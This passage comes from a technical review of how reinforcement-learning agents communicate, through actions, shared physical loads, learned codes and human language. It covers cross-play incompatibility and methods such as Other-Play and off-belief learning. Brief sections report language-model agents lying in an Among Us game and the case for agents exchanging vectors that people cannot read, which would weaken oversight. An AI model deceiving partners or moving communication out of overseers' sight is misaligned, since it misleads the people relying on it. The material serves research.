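If agents can send messages freely and reliably, signalling through moves makes little sense in a cooperative task. The case for it rests on teams that have no channel or cannot trust the one they have. (When agents' interests differ, a move can also be more credible than a free message, as with a binding offer in a negotiation.)

Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, study a team with no channel at all. A leader and a follower jointly steer a system towards a target that only the leader knows, and both can see the system's state. The leader's control input is a sum of three terms:

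v = −Kx + c + s

The term −Kx corrects for the current state x. The offset c steers the system towards the follower's current estimate of the target, which the leader can also calculate. The signal s is a small deliberate disturbance that carries information about the true target. The follower knows K, x and c, so it can subtract the predictable part of the movement, leaving s plus random noise. A stronger signal lets the follower learn the target faster but disturbs the system more.

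Chen and Gündüz prove that the follower's error shrinks steadily towards zero if the leader keeps signalling in every direction it can. In simulations, the total cost came close to the minimum possible with a perfect channel. This is strong evidence that a well-designed signal can add little to the total cost, but the designers wrote the signalling code themselves and both agents knew the equations of motion. The agents were also physically coupled, which gave the signal a path that many teams lack.

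*Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) argues that signalling through actions remains relevant even where installing a radio seems simpler, because no real channel has unlimited capacity or perfect reliability. *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* shows that when both kinds of channel are noisy, implicit communication (signalling through actions) can outperform various designs with an explicit channel by an arbitrarily large factor. This result applies to particular control problems, so it doesn't mean that actions usually work better than messages.

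More recent experiments confirm that learned channels can be fragile. In *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents that used messages almost always crossed a simulated road junction successfully. Limiting the bandwidth reduced their performance by about 10 to 30%, and corrupting the messages reduced it by about 60%.

Lee and colleagues then compared two versions of their method on ten robot tasks, including driving, moving materials and opening doors with two hands. The version without messages did best on seven tasks, and the version with messages on the other three. Both beat four earlier methods, two of which used communication.

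Lee and colleagues call the version without messages "implicit", but its agents do not signal through their moves. During training, each agent learns to use its own observations to reconstruct hidden facts about the world and the messages it would have received. After training, it relies on this reconstruction alone. The results are therefore evidence that agents can often do without messages, not that moves make good signals.

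Lee and colleagues also tested three variants of ICP on three of the tasks. The table compares the best variant on each task with their own message-free version.

| Task | ICP, best variant | Message-free version |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in a parking lot | 35.6% success | 63.7% success |
| Four-legged robots passing a gate | 70.5% success | 96.4% success |
| Two robot hands opening a door | 52.5% success | 95.0% success |

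ICP is at a disadvantage with cars and robot hands because it needs scouting actions, which reveal information at a uniform cost, and neither has an obvious equivalent of a Hanabi hint. Wang and colleagues leave environments without scouting actions to future work. ICP also assumes that every agent can see exactly which action its partners took, as players can in a card game, but robots often cannot.

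Wittner finds renewed interest in implicit communication but notes another weakness: agents must learn to tell deliberate signals from the ordinary side effects of a partner's work. One response is a 2023 method that Wittner describes as tacit communication, in which agents first cooperate over an explicit channel that the designers gradually close during training. The agents then coordinate through the environment alone and perform about as well as agents that still exchange messages. The method works only if the agents' paths through the environment are not entirely independent, because otherwise one agent's actions cannot affect another.

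## When physics already carries the information

Lee and colleagues' agents often did as well without messages, because each could work out from its own observations most of what a message would have contained. A receiver may sense a partner's push through an object they both hold, watch the partner move, or see the same part of the world as the partner. A side channel is any route by which information reaches the receiver without a message.

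When agents use a side channel deliberately, they are communicating implicitly. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), for example, a robot negotiates a route with a person by how it moves the object they are carrying. A side channel also carries information when no agent is trying to signal.

### Less to gain and less reason to learn

Suppose the receiver in the two-exit problem can feel a draught, which comes from the open exit 90% of the time. Following the draught earns 0.9 on average, so a perfect code can add only 0.1, compared with 0.5 if there were no draught.

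The draught also weakens the pressure to learn a code. As before, the sender transmits the right symbol with probability ½ + x. If the receiver follows the symbol with probability f and the draught otherwise, then

J = 0.9(1 − f) + f(½ + x)

∂J/∂f = x − 0.4 and ∂J/∂x = f

Following symbols more often benefits the receiver only if the sender is right more than 90% of the time. The draught therefore discourages communication as the hatch does, but with a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.6. If the draught were always right, ∂J/∂f would be x − ½, which is never positive.

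*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) shows that communication makes no difference to a team's best performance if each agent's own observation reveals the full state. The same holds if no agent can observe anything, because the agents are equally ignorant. A message is valuable only when the sender knows something useful that the receiver does not, which is why the messages in the matrix games were redundant.

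A new channel design may therefore show no benefit on a task with a strong side channel, however good the design is. Researchers can check for this by training one team with no channel and another whose receiver gets a perfect message. The difference between their scores is roughly the most that any design could add.

### What a robot can feel through a shared load

Contact can carry a surprising amount of information. Cao, An and colleagues (2026), in *PAINT*, trained four-legged robots to help carry a load by following a partner's push, without a force sensor. The method relies on the equation of motion for the robot's arm:

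Jᵀw = Mq̈ + Cq̇ + g − τ

Here w is the partner's push and twist, J describes how a force at the hand acts on the joints, and q is the vector of joint positions. The terms on the right are the effects of inertia, motion and gravity, minus the torque τ from the robot's motors. The robot can compute all of these, so any movement that its own motors and weight do not explain must come from the partner.

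A neural network learns to estimate the push from recent joint readings. In simulation, with pushes of up to 40 newtons in each direction, four readings covering 0.08 seconds gave an average error of about 3 newtons for a 2 kg load and 8 newtons for an 8 kg load. A single reading gave a larger error (4.4 newtons for the 2 kg load), because a push shows up in how the joints move over time.

Cao and colleagues then ran the same trained policy on teams of two to four robots, which carried loads together without exchanging data. They call the load an "implicit physical consensus channel" because it combines the robots' pushes into one force that each robot can sense.

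Force carries only certain kinds of information. A robot that feels the combined force cannot tell one strong push from two weaker ones. It also learns which way to go but not what lies ahead, and the robots followed their leader into walls. Messages about obstacles could still help the team, even if it needs none about direction.

### Three robot tasks with a two-bit channel

Chauhan and Bera examined how the value of a message changes with physical coupling, meaning how strongly the agents' bodies affect each other. In each of their three simulated tasks, one agent sees which of four places is the target, and the other has to act without seeing it.

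- In the uncoupled task, a drone sees which of four sectors contains the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The vehicle can sense the goal only from within 0.7 metres.
- In the partly coupled task, two robot arms grip a bar by friction and must lift it and carry it to the target.
- In the rigidly coupled task, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles.

In both carrying tasks, Chauhan and Bera also blinded the receiver to information that would reveal the target. In the bar task, the receiver could not see the bar's position, speed or tilt, or its partner's hand, but could still sense its own joints.

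The experiment compared four teams. Two had senders limited to 2 bits per decision, just enough to identify one of four places. One of these senders was scripted to transmit the target's number. The other learned to choose among four codes, training on gradients from the receiver, as in DIAL. The third team received an unrestricted message, and the fourth received none. The table shows average success over 25 training runs per condition.

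| Message | Uncoupled | Partly coupled | Rigidly coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Scripted, 2 bits | 0.999 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Learned, 2 bits | 0.983 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
| None | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.999 |

With rigid handles, no message improved on silence, because silent teams already succeeded almost every time. In the uncoupled task, every channel helped. Silent teams scored zero there, but this exaggerates the benefit of communication because the silent vehicle had learned to stand still to avoid wasting effort. A fairer baseline is the 24.2% success rate of a hand-written driver that picks a sector at random.

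In the partly coupled task, the scripted sender beat the learned one by 0.374 (95% interval ±0.125), although both had 2 bits of capacity. The learned sender beat silence by only 0.068 ± 0.163, so it may have contributed nothing. Limited capacity cannot explain the gap between the two senders, because 2 bits were enough for the scripted one.

### Finding a code is the hard part

Success rose from 0.562 to 0.857 when the learned sender started with a receiver that had already trained with the scripted sender. The learned sender still had to find its own code. Of the 25 paired runs, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 stayed the same.

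They conclude that the likely obstacle is discovering a code, since the channel can carry a useful one and the code survives further training once the agents have it.

The scripted condition also supports this conclusion. An untrained receiver learned from a sender with a fixed code, and the team reached 0.936. So a receiver can learn from a competent sender, and a sender can usually learn from a competent receiver, but they often fail when both start untrained. A joint exploration problem would produce this pattern, and the pattern also suggests that Chauhan and Bera are wrong to attribute the failure to the sender's search alone.

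However, besides having a trained receiver, the new runs inherited both agents' movement skills and the network that estimates returns, and they trained for 15 million steps on top of the original 15 million. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that these advantages inflate the improvement. A useful control would start with agents that can already carry the bar but have never used a code, and give them the same total training.

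Chauhan and Bera report that the learned sender used only one of its codes for roughly the first 2 million steps, and that a channel that looked like a failure at 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million steps. All the untrained teams stopped at 15 million steps, so some of those that failed might have needed more time.

The silent teams' score of 0.494 suggests another possible explanation. Chauhan and Bera state that contact forces in this task do not reveal the target, but a receiver guessing among four targets would be right only a quarter of the time, and some silent teams did about as well as the best teams with messages. Perhaps the receiver feels where its partner is pulling, or the arm that sees the target does most of the steering while the other holds on. In either case, physical contact partly replaces messages, so the receiver has less reason to try following meaningless symbols.

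### Other learning methods

Chauhan and Bera also ran published methods in the same set-up, with the same 2 bits, but tried most of them only on the uncoupled task.

| Method | Uncoupled | Partly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| RIAL | 0.998 | 0.691 |
| ST-DRU, a version of DIAL's noisy unit that sends hard symbols in training too | 0.998 | 0.486 |
| DIAL's original noisy unit | 0.991 | not run |
| Chauhan and Bera's learned sender | 0.983 | 0.562 |
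| Signalling and listening losses of Eccles and colleagues | 0.931 | not run |

RIAL did better than Chauhan and Bera's channel on both tasks. In the partly coupled task, it beat silence by 0.196 (p = 0.013), so the finding that a learned sender is no better than silence does not apply to every method. RIAL was still 0.245 behind the scripted sender. Its lead over Chauhan and Bera's channel is surprising, since RIAL lost to DIAL in the 2016 experiments.

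The signalling and listening losses gave slightly worse results than the plain learned sender in the uncoupled task, where agents had no trouble finding a code. The partly coupled task would have been a much better test. The losses were not tested there, so the results don't show whether this known remedy for the joint exploration problem would close the gap.

Chauhan and Bera tested only one family of learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They tried a version with a central value estimate, which gives the algorithm more information during training, but this did not help. The learned sender scored 0.531 over 11 runs.

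### Cross-play in the uncoupled task

The codes that worked did not transfer between teams. Chauhan and Bera paired every sender from the uncoupled task with every receiver from the other 24 runs, for 600 combinations. Success was 0.980 with the training partner and 0.144 with other partners. Because 0.144 is below the 0.242 achieved by the driver that ignores messages and guesses a sector, the unfamiliar codes were misleading the receivers.

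In the two-exit problem, swapping the two symbols would make any two working codes compatible. Here, the best single relabelling of the four codes recovered only 17% of the lost performance. Relabelling randomly shuffled data recovered 9%, so some of that gain may not reflect a real match.

One likely reason is that the symbols encode more than sectors. Chauhan and Bera found that they carried about as much information about which way the vehicle should steer as about where the goal was. The right steering direction changes as the vehicle moves, so a symbol can mean different things at different moments. They also prove that the best message under a tight limit depends on what would improve the receiver's choice, not on everything the sender sees, which is consistent with this mixture. In one small example, a code designed to describe the state lost 47% of the value that communication could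 have added.

They also tried a different relabelling at each stage of an episode, which did slightly worse than a single one. But episodes usually ended early, so one of the four stages had only about nine steps of data per pair and another only about two, which is too little to work out what the symbols meant.

### Is coupling the cause?

Chauhan and Bera argue that the value of a message depends on how strongly the agents are coupled. Consistent with this, the difference between an unrestricted message and silence falls from about 0.76 in the uncoupled task (using the guessing driver as the baseline) to 0.49 in the partly coupled task and 0.001 in the rigid one.

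But the three tasks also differ in their robots, their goals and the precision they require. The arms must bring the bar within 7 centimetres of the target, while the humanoids have a margin of 30 centimetres. Carrying a load held only by friction is also harder in itself. *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (2025) explains that a rigid attachment spreads forces and keeps robots coordinated automatically, whereas robots that hold a load by contact alone must keep their grip and time their lift together. The partly coupled task may therefore be difficult for reasons unrelated to messages.

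Chauhan and Bera could have compared the bar task with and without the blinding, keeping the robots, goal and reward the same. They built a switch for this but ran the task only with the blinding on, so the experiment doesn't show how much closing the side channel changed. The comparison would also test shared observation more than physical coupling, because the switch affects only what the receiver observes and the arms hold the same bar either way.

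The rigid task also does not show that the second humanoid learns where the target is. Chauhan and Bera's explanation is that it gets this information by sensing its own joints, and the results of Cao and colleagues make that plausible. But the first humanoid might just pull its partner along. A probe trained to predict the target from the second humanoid's joint readings would help distinguish these explanations.

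There is also evidence that messages can be useful even when agents are rigidly coupled. A popular set of tests divides a single simulated body among several agents, each controlling some of the joints. Chauhan and Bera criticise research that relies on such tests because they expect messages to have no value there. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) removed messages from such agents whenever they acted in the environment. The reward fell from 2527 to 982 for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, but did not fall for a four-legged body split among four agents.

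The agents had messages when they practised inside a learned model of the world, so part of that fall could come from their lack of practice at acting without them. According to the paper, training a model without messages would better test whether the task needs them.

Huang, Mordatch and Pathak (2020), in *One Policy to Control Them All*, give a clearer reason why connected limbs might need messages. They trained one small controller to run every limb of many different bodies. Each limb sensed only itself and exchanged messages with its neighbours. With one-way messages, walkers with four to seven limbs learned to move somewhat, but those with two or three learned nothing useful. Two-way messages worked for all of them.

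A two-limbed body has to hop, while a larger one can walk, and a limb's own sensors do not easily show which kind of body it belongs to. Rigid joints transmit forces between the limbs but may not transmit this information. Whether a message is redundant therefore depends on what the agents need to know as well as how firmly they are connected.

### An earlier comparison with unequal channels

*Engineered over Emergent Communication in MARL* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) also compared an engineered message with a learned one, before Chauhan and Bera did. Two agents had to reach different goals on a grid within 200 steps, and each could see only two squares away. In the learned version, an agent's network chose a move and a one-bit message at each step. In the engineered version, the agent simulated its next few steps and sent a summary of them.

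| Grid | No messages | Learned message | Engineered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The gap is large, but so is the difference in capacity. Chauhan and Bera describe the engineered message as a continuous vector without giving its size. A fuller version of the paper specifies eight symbols, each from an alphabet of eight, or 24 bits. The engineered agents could therefore send 24 times as much information per step.

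Larger messages would probably not have helped the learned version. Hill and colleagues tried them, and agents reliably succeeded more than 1% of the time only when each message was a single symbol with two or three possible values. Limiting the engineered message to one bit would have made the comparison better, but it still would not have compared a hand-written code with a learned one, because the "engineered" agents also learned from reward what to put in their messages. The designers supplied only the planning step and the structure of the message.

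The 0% for agents without messages is also suspicious. If two agents each wandered until they saw a goal, then walked to it and stopped, they would end up on different goals in a fair share of episodes. The zero score therefore suggests that training failed, not that the task is impossible without messages.

In another experiment, on a 6×6 grid, both agents could see both goals. They went directly to different goals in 89.4% of episodes, and in 88.6% when Hill and colleagues replaced every message with 0. The agents normally used 0 as one of their two symbols, so this test avoids the problem of blank messages they had never seen. Hill and colleagues take the small drop as confirmation that the messages were useful, but they report no margin of error, and a difference of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

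The agents probably coordinated mainly because they could both see the same goals. One agent moved up at least three times as often as down, and the other moved down more often than up, which would fit a convention where one takes the higher goal and the other takes the lower one. Two agents that see the same goals can follow such a rule without exchanging anything. When Hill and colleagues let each agent see only its partner's goal, so that the agents depended on messages, the learned version never reached a working policy.

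## Codes that only the training partners can read

A weakness of a free channel is that its symbols are interchangeable, as 0 and 1 are in the two-exit problem. Moves share this weakness to a much smaller extent. With k symbols for k meanings, there are k! equally good codes, or 24 for four meanings, so chance events early in each training run determine which one the agents learn.

If two runs pick their codes at random, a sender from one and a receiver from the other agree on one symbol on average, however large k is. Their success rate is therefore 1/k, the same as guessing. With four meanings, one such pair in 24 agrees on the whole code and nine in 24 disagree about every symbol. (Chauhan and Bera's mismatched teams did even worse than guessing.)

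More training doesn't make the codes converge. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, trace the explanation to the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed signalling as a game in 1969. Once a convention works, it is rational for both sides to keep it, even if it is arbitrary, because an agent that switches alone will be misunderstood.

Environment actions differ in their effects and in the reward they earn or lose, so one code can be better than another. In the example of the sender with two cranks, the strong crank earns 1 and the weak one earns 0.7. The table shows the team's total reward when the receiver understands the code.

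| Sender's rule | Exits equally likely | Left exit open 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong crank means left | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| Strong crank means right | 1.85 | 1.79 |
| Always the strong crank, no signal | 1.5 | 1.7 |

If the exits are equally likely to be open, the two codes still work equally well. If the left exit is open more often, the better code uses the strong crank for left, and two teams that had never met could both work this out. With interchangeable symbols such as 0 and 1, unequal frequencies alone would not help, because either symbol would be an equally good name for the more common exit.

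The better code's advantage can be small, though. If the left exit is open with probability p, the advantage is 0.3(2p − 1), or 0.012 when p is 0.52. A team learning from noisy rewards could easily end up with the worse code.

### Different languages, even within one team

Thomas, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-lingual agents through multi-headed neural networks*, trained four separate pairs of agents on the digit-sum game of Eccles and colleagues, using the same signalling and listening losses. Each pair developed a different language, as expected, since a sender with 20 symbols can give each of ten digits its own symbol in about 670 billion ways.

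Thomas and colleagues then gave every agent a new partner for 75,000 episodes. The agents learned a new code but overwrote the old one, and their reward dropped sharply when they returned to their first partners. Giving each agent a separate output layer for every partner prevented this. But each agent must identify its current partner and still has to train with every new one. The number of languages also grows with the square of the number of agents.

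Two agents can communicate successfully while each sends messages in a different code. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of agents with separate networks to pick up the more valuable of two items together. Each agent could see the value of only one item. The pairs succeeded 98.7% of the time. When an agent played with a copy of itself, success fell to 6.5%, because it had learned to read its partner's messages but had never needed to read its own.

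| Training | Success with training partners | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, sometimes paired with themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents in changing pairs | 97.7% | 94.4% |

Adding a third agent encourages a shared language because the agents get no label identifying their partner. Agent A can interpret messages most easily if B and C send the same code, and B likewise benefits if A and C do, so all three end up with one language. However, a second group trained separately would have no reason to choose the same language.

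### Training against relabelled partners

Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner at the first meeting, with no time to adapt. The method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* prepares agents for this by relabelling the environment at random in each training episode, differently for each agent. It swaps only labels that make no difference to the task. The agents maximise

J_OP = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

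where φ is a random relabelling and the average runs over all of them. An agent can't profit from a convention that depends on those labels, since its partner may be following a swapped version.

The paper illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play choose one of the nine and always match their training partner, but they match an agent from another run only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

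A free channel has no odd lever. In the two-exit problem, swapping 0 and 1 leaves the task unchanged, so half of the time the partner follows the opposite code. With x and y measuring how consistently the sender and receiver use a code, as before, the objective becomes

J_OP = ½(½ + 2xy) + ½(½ − 2xy) = ½

Under Other-Play, every code scores the same as guessing, so the gradient is zero everywhere. If the receiver also had the hatch, with its reward of 0.6, it would learn to take the hatch every time. That policy correctly reflects the fact that strangers can't use the channel, but Other-Play doesn't make the channel usable.

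People solve this problem by agreeing on a code beforehand. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) gives the example of Hanabi players who follow the H-group conventions, a published set of rules, and can therefore play with others who follow them.

In Hanabi, Other-Play treats the five colours as interchangeable. Twenty members of a board game club each played with an Other-Play agent and with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Fifteen of the 20 scored higher with the Other-Play agent, and two scored the same with both.

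Shuffling the colours does not remove private conventions that work the same way for every colour. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, a rule that a partner it hadn't trained with could not guess.

The designers must also list the symmetries in advance. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that in a cooking game the symmetries depend on the kitchen's layout. For example, up and down may be interchangeable in a symmetrical kitchen but not in others.

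### Reading only what an action shows

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs no list of symmetries. An agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but plans as if everyone will act sensibly from now on. If π₀ picks actions at random, the agent infers nothing from its partner's choice of action and learns only what the environment discloses, such as the colour of a card after a colour hint.

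The test was a game with two ways to communicate, only one of which reduces the team's reward. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, while declining to guess earns 0.5. Alice can switch on a light at no penalty, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which subtracts 5 points, or end the game for a reward of 1.

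An off-belief agent evaluates Alice's choices like this:

- The light is equally likely with a cat or a dog if Alice acts at random, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, so Bob declines and the team gets 0.5.
- Ending the game earns 1.
- Removing the barrier costs 5, but Bob sees the pet and guesses correctly, so the team gets 10 − 5 = 5.

Alice therefore removes the barrier. In ten training runs, agents trained with off-belief learning earned 5 with every partner. Agents trained with self-play used the light, so pairs from different runs earned 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise, for an average near zero.

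The assumption about the future matters as much as the one about the past. An agent that also expected Bob's guess to be random would value the barrier at about −4.8 and end the game, as agents trained to respond to a random partner did.

In the two-exit problem, no action works like the barrier, so a receiver trained with off-belief learning would ignore the symbols and guess. Lo and colleagues therefore used off-belief learning only in the first stage of the phone-booth maze, before the agents needed a code.

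Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the agents' choices, the method has a single solution. Independent runs should therefore produce matching policies. The proof covers games in which agents take turns. When agents move at the same time, the designer must first put their moves in order, and the order chosen can affect the result.

The method can also reintroduce conventions gradually. A second-level agent interprets past actions as if a first-level agent had taken them, and each higher level does the same with the level below it. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, a second-level agent can infer that the partner has information that counts against it. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column uses a model trained on records of online games to imitate human players.

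| Method | Training partner | Partner from another run | Imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score about three points lower with their training partner, but their score barely drops further when the partner changes. By level 4, the agents have regained those points and remain nearly as compatible with new partners.

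The difference between SAD and Other-Play in this table is larger than the effect of relabelling alone, because the Other-Play agents also learned to predict which cards were playable and had a different network. In the original experiments, relabelling alone raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, the prediction task alone raised it to 17.65, and the two together raised it to 22.07.

In the pet game, levels above the first began to differ between runs, although the proof implies they should not. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that rarely occur in training, where small errors grow from one level to the next. The light coming on is one such situation if the agents normally leave it off, so a signal that carries no penalty can still pick up an accidental meaning.

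A simpler method had overtaken these by 2026. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), the best cross-play scores in Hanabi came from a standard policy-gradient algorithm with an unusually large entropy bonus. A large enough bonus makes agents treat equivalent options alike. This helps in Hanabi, where hints reveal true facts. When messages are arbitrary symbols, however, a sender that treats 0 and 1 alike transmits no information.

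### Using costs to break the tie

Agents might also agree on a code by giving the lowest-cost signal to the most common meaning. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* with five goals, the most common of which came up 44% of the time. The sender had 17 actions. One had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group.

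The costs determine which group of actions stands for which goal, but not which of the four actions in that group to use. Self-play teams chose one arbitrarily, and their success fell from 0.95 with training partners to 0.24 with new ones. A receiver can avoid this drop by reading all four actions in a group the same way.

Other-Play would teach receivers to do that if the designer supplied the groups. The method of Bullard and colleagues finds them automatically:

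1. Train several teams and keep the best.
2. For each pair of teams, look for a relabelling that turns one team's policy into the other's.
3. Add the relabellings that fit to the list of symmetries, and train new teams with Other-Play.
4. Repeat until teams do as well with new partners as with their own.

The method assumes that if two teams have both found a best code, any difference between their codes is arbitrary. This fails if a team is stuck with a poor code, because the comparison then produces a false symmetry. With good teams, the method scored 0.93 with both old and new partners, the same as Other-Play when given the correct groups.

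Removing either the costs or the unequal frequencies destroyed the advantage:

| Success with new partners | Goals equally common | Some goals more common |
|---|---|---|
| All actions free | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Actions with different costs | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The score of 0.27 is lower than the 0.44 a receiver would get by always naming the most common goal, probably because the training loss rewards accurate probabilities. A receiver that learns nothing from the signals and guesses each goal as often as it occurs would score 0.28.

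Signalling through bodily movement is a harder test. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) had simulated robot arms signal by moving four joints, with a penalty for the energy used. The penalty makes these movements environment actions, although they change nothing else in the environment. Agents did not immediately understand new partners, so the researchers trained an outside observer on some of the arms and tested it on others.

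| Number of meanings | Always naming the commonest | Observer sees the movement | Observer sees only the energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The energy used carried at least part of the meaning, but observers mostly failed to pick it out from the other details of the movement. Training the arms to save energy before they learned to signal raised the score for ten full movements from 0.30 to 0.56. Success also fell as the number of meanings grew. The rarer meanings had similar frequencies, so swapping their energy levels made little difference, and different arms ordered them differently. Similarly, the cranks' margin almost vanishes when the exits are nearly equally likely.

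An engineer could get the same effect on a free channel by assigning a penalty to each symbol. But every team would need the same list of penalties, and designers who can agree on that could agree on the code itself. Energy is more useful because the environment determines how much each signal uses, and the amounts are the same for every team.

### Messages that describe what the sender sees

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, train messages on a task of their own instead of on reward. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an input and one that reconstructs it. Each agent compresses the features of its current view into a short string of bits, sends the string, and learns by trying to recover those features from it:

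loss = ‖ features − reconstruction ‖²

The other agents learn from reward how to act on the strings. The sender's messages therefore become informative before the other agents learn to use them. The signalling loss of Eccles and colleagues has the same aim. Lin and colleagues compared the two methods on three games. In the first, agents tell each other what is in a photograph. In the second, they must open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents look for a goal.

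| How messages learn | Photographs, reward | Doors, reward | Goal, steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Reward, with signalling and listening losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

When Lin and colleagues added a reward-trained message policy on top of the autoencoder, results got worse in the first two games and stayed about the same in the third. They suggest that this brought back the joint exploration problem. The result is good evidence for giving messages a training signal other than reward, though each agent uses one image network for both speaking and acting, so reward may still shape the messages indirectly.

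The autoencoder doesn't make different agents' codes compatible. In the two-exit problem, a sender can reconstruct its view equally well whether 0 stands for left or right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents "need not use the same symbols to mean the same things", and their main experiments pair agents only with the partners they trained with.

Describing everything also wastes capacity. Suppose the sender sees the exits and wallpaper that is either striped or plain, but can send only one bit. If the wallpaper fills more of the view than the exits do, the autoencoder reduces its error most by reporting the wallpaper, and the receiver has to guess about the exits. Lin and colleagues concede that their method may fail when agents have to be selective. The modest score on photographs may be an example, since the receiver needs only the type of object but the message has to describe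 the whole picture.

### Borrowing human words

The word "left" is as arbitrary as the symbol 0, but every team can learn its meaning from the same source. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), senders alternated between playing a communication game and learning the usual names of objects in pictures. They still communicated perfectly, and many of their symbols now matched those names.

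Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to act and also to produce and interpret descriptions of their observations in a human-defined language. These agents did better than agents that invented their own codes, and they worked better with new partners. Like a published convention, the human-defined language settles which code the agents use. As with the autoencoder, an accurate description may leave out what the receiver needs or bury it in detail.

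Further training on task reward can push messages away from the borrowed human language. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) calls this language drift. In the two-exit problem, a team that already uses "left" and "right" correctly has x and y above zero, so reward strengthens that code. But reward does not preserve grammar, or any word that the task doesn't use. A sender could shorten "the left exit is open" to "open open left" without losing reward.

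Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, limit drift by having a language model trained on ordinary text propose several sentences. Training on the task then affects which one the agent picks. In a game about identifying pictures, people understood these agents better than agents trained in other ways. The agent can still pick a fluent sentence that its partner has learned to read in an unusual way, so an outsider may misunderstand it.

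*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts a language model under stronger pressure by training it to play a version of Among Us, in which crewmates discuss which of them is the impostor. Training on game reward alone made a model better than a larger untrained one. Adding a listening loss, which trains agents to work out the impostor's identity, greatly raised the success rate, and a separate reward for helpful messages raised it further.

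This listening loss is safer than the one Eccles and colleagues used because it trains the receiver to reach a correct answer, not just to react. It also improved speaking. Even without the speaking reward, the agents wrote coherent messages and often shared their suspicions.

The messages stayed readable, but crewmates sometimes lied, even though they were trying to find the impostor together. A reader could understand every message and still be misled about the game.

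Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) doubt that agents should keep to human language. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, they argue that language models compute with high-dimensional vectors and lose information when they turn these into words, though they accept that words help people oversee the agents. Agents that exchanged learned vectors instead might lose less information, but their codes could again be incompatible.

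Language models also reopen the question of whether to separate messages from actions, since one stream of text can contain both. *LangSuitE* (2024), a platform for agents in text-based worlds, adds communicative actions to the agent's ordinary action list. If an agent picks one entry per step, it must choose between sending a message and taking another action, as with any single list, though its words already have meanings.

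Agents that share a language can still fail to agree on who should do what. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* cites work from 2026 in which language models failed to coordinate even in simple environments, whether they chose actions directly or wrote programs to choose them.

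## Free messages between agents with different interests

Agents that share a language can understand a message without knowing whether to believe it. Agents with a common reward rarely need to doubt a message, because a receiver's mistake lowers the sender's reward too. When rewards differ, a sender may gain by misleading its partner. Cheap talk makes this easy. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* points out that a message has no built-in link to what the sender does, so it can be a lie.

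### A sender that wants the receiver to fail

Suppose the sender in the two-exit problem earns 1 when the receiver picks the closed exit. As before, x and y measure how consistently the sender and receiver, respectively, use a code. The receiver's average reward is ½ + 2xy and the sender's is ½ − 2xy. The receiver's gradient is still 2x, but the sender's is now −2y.

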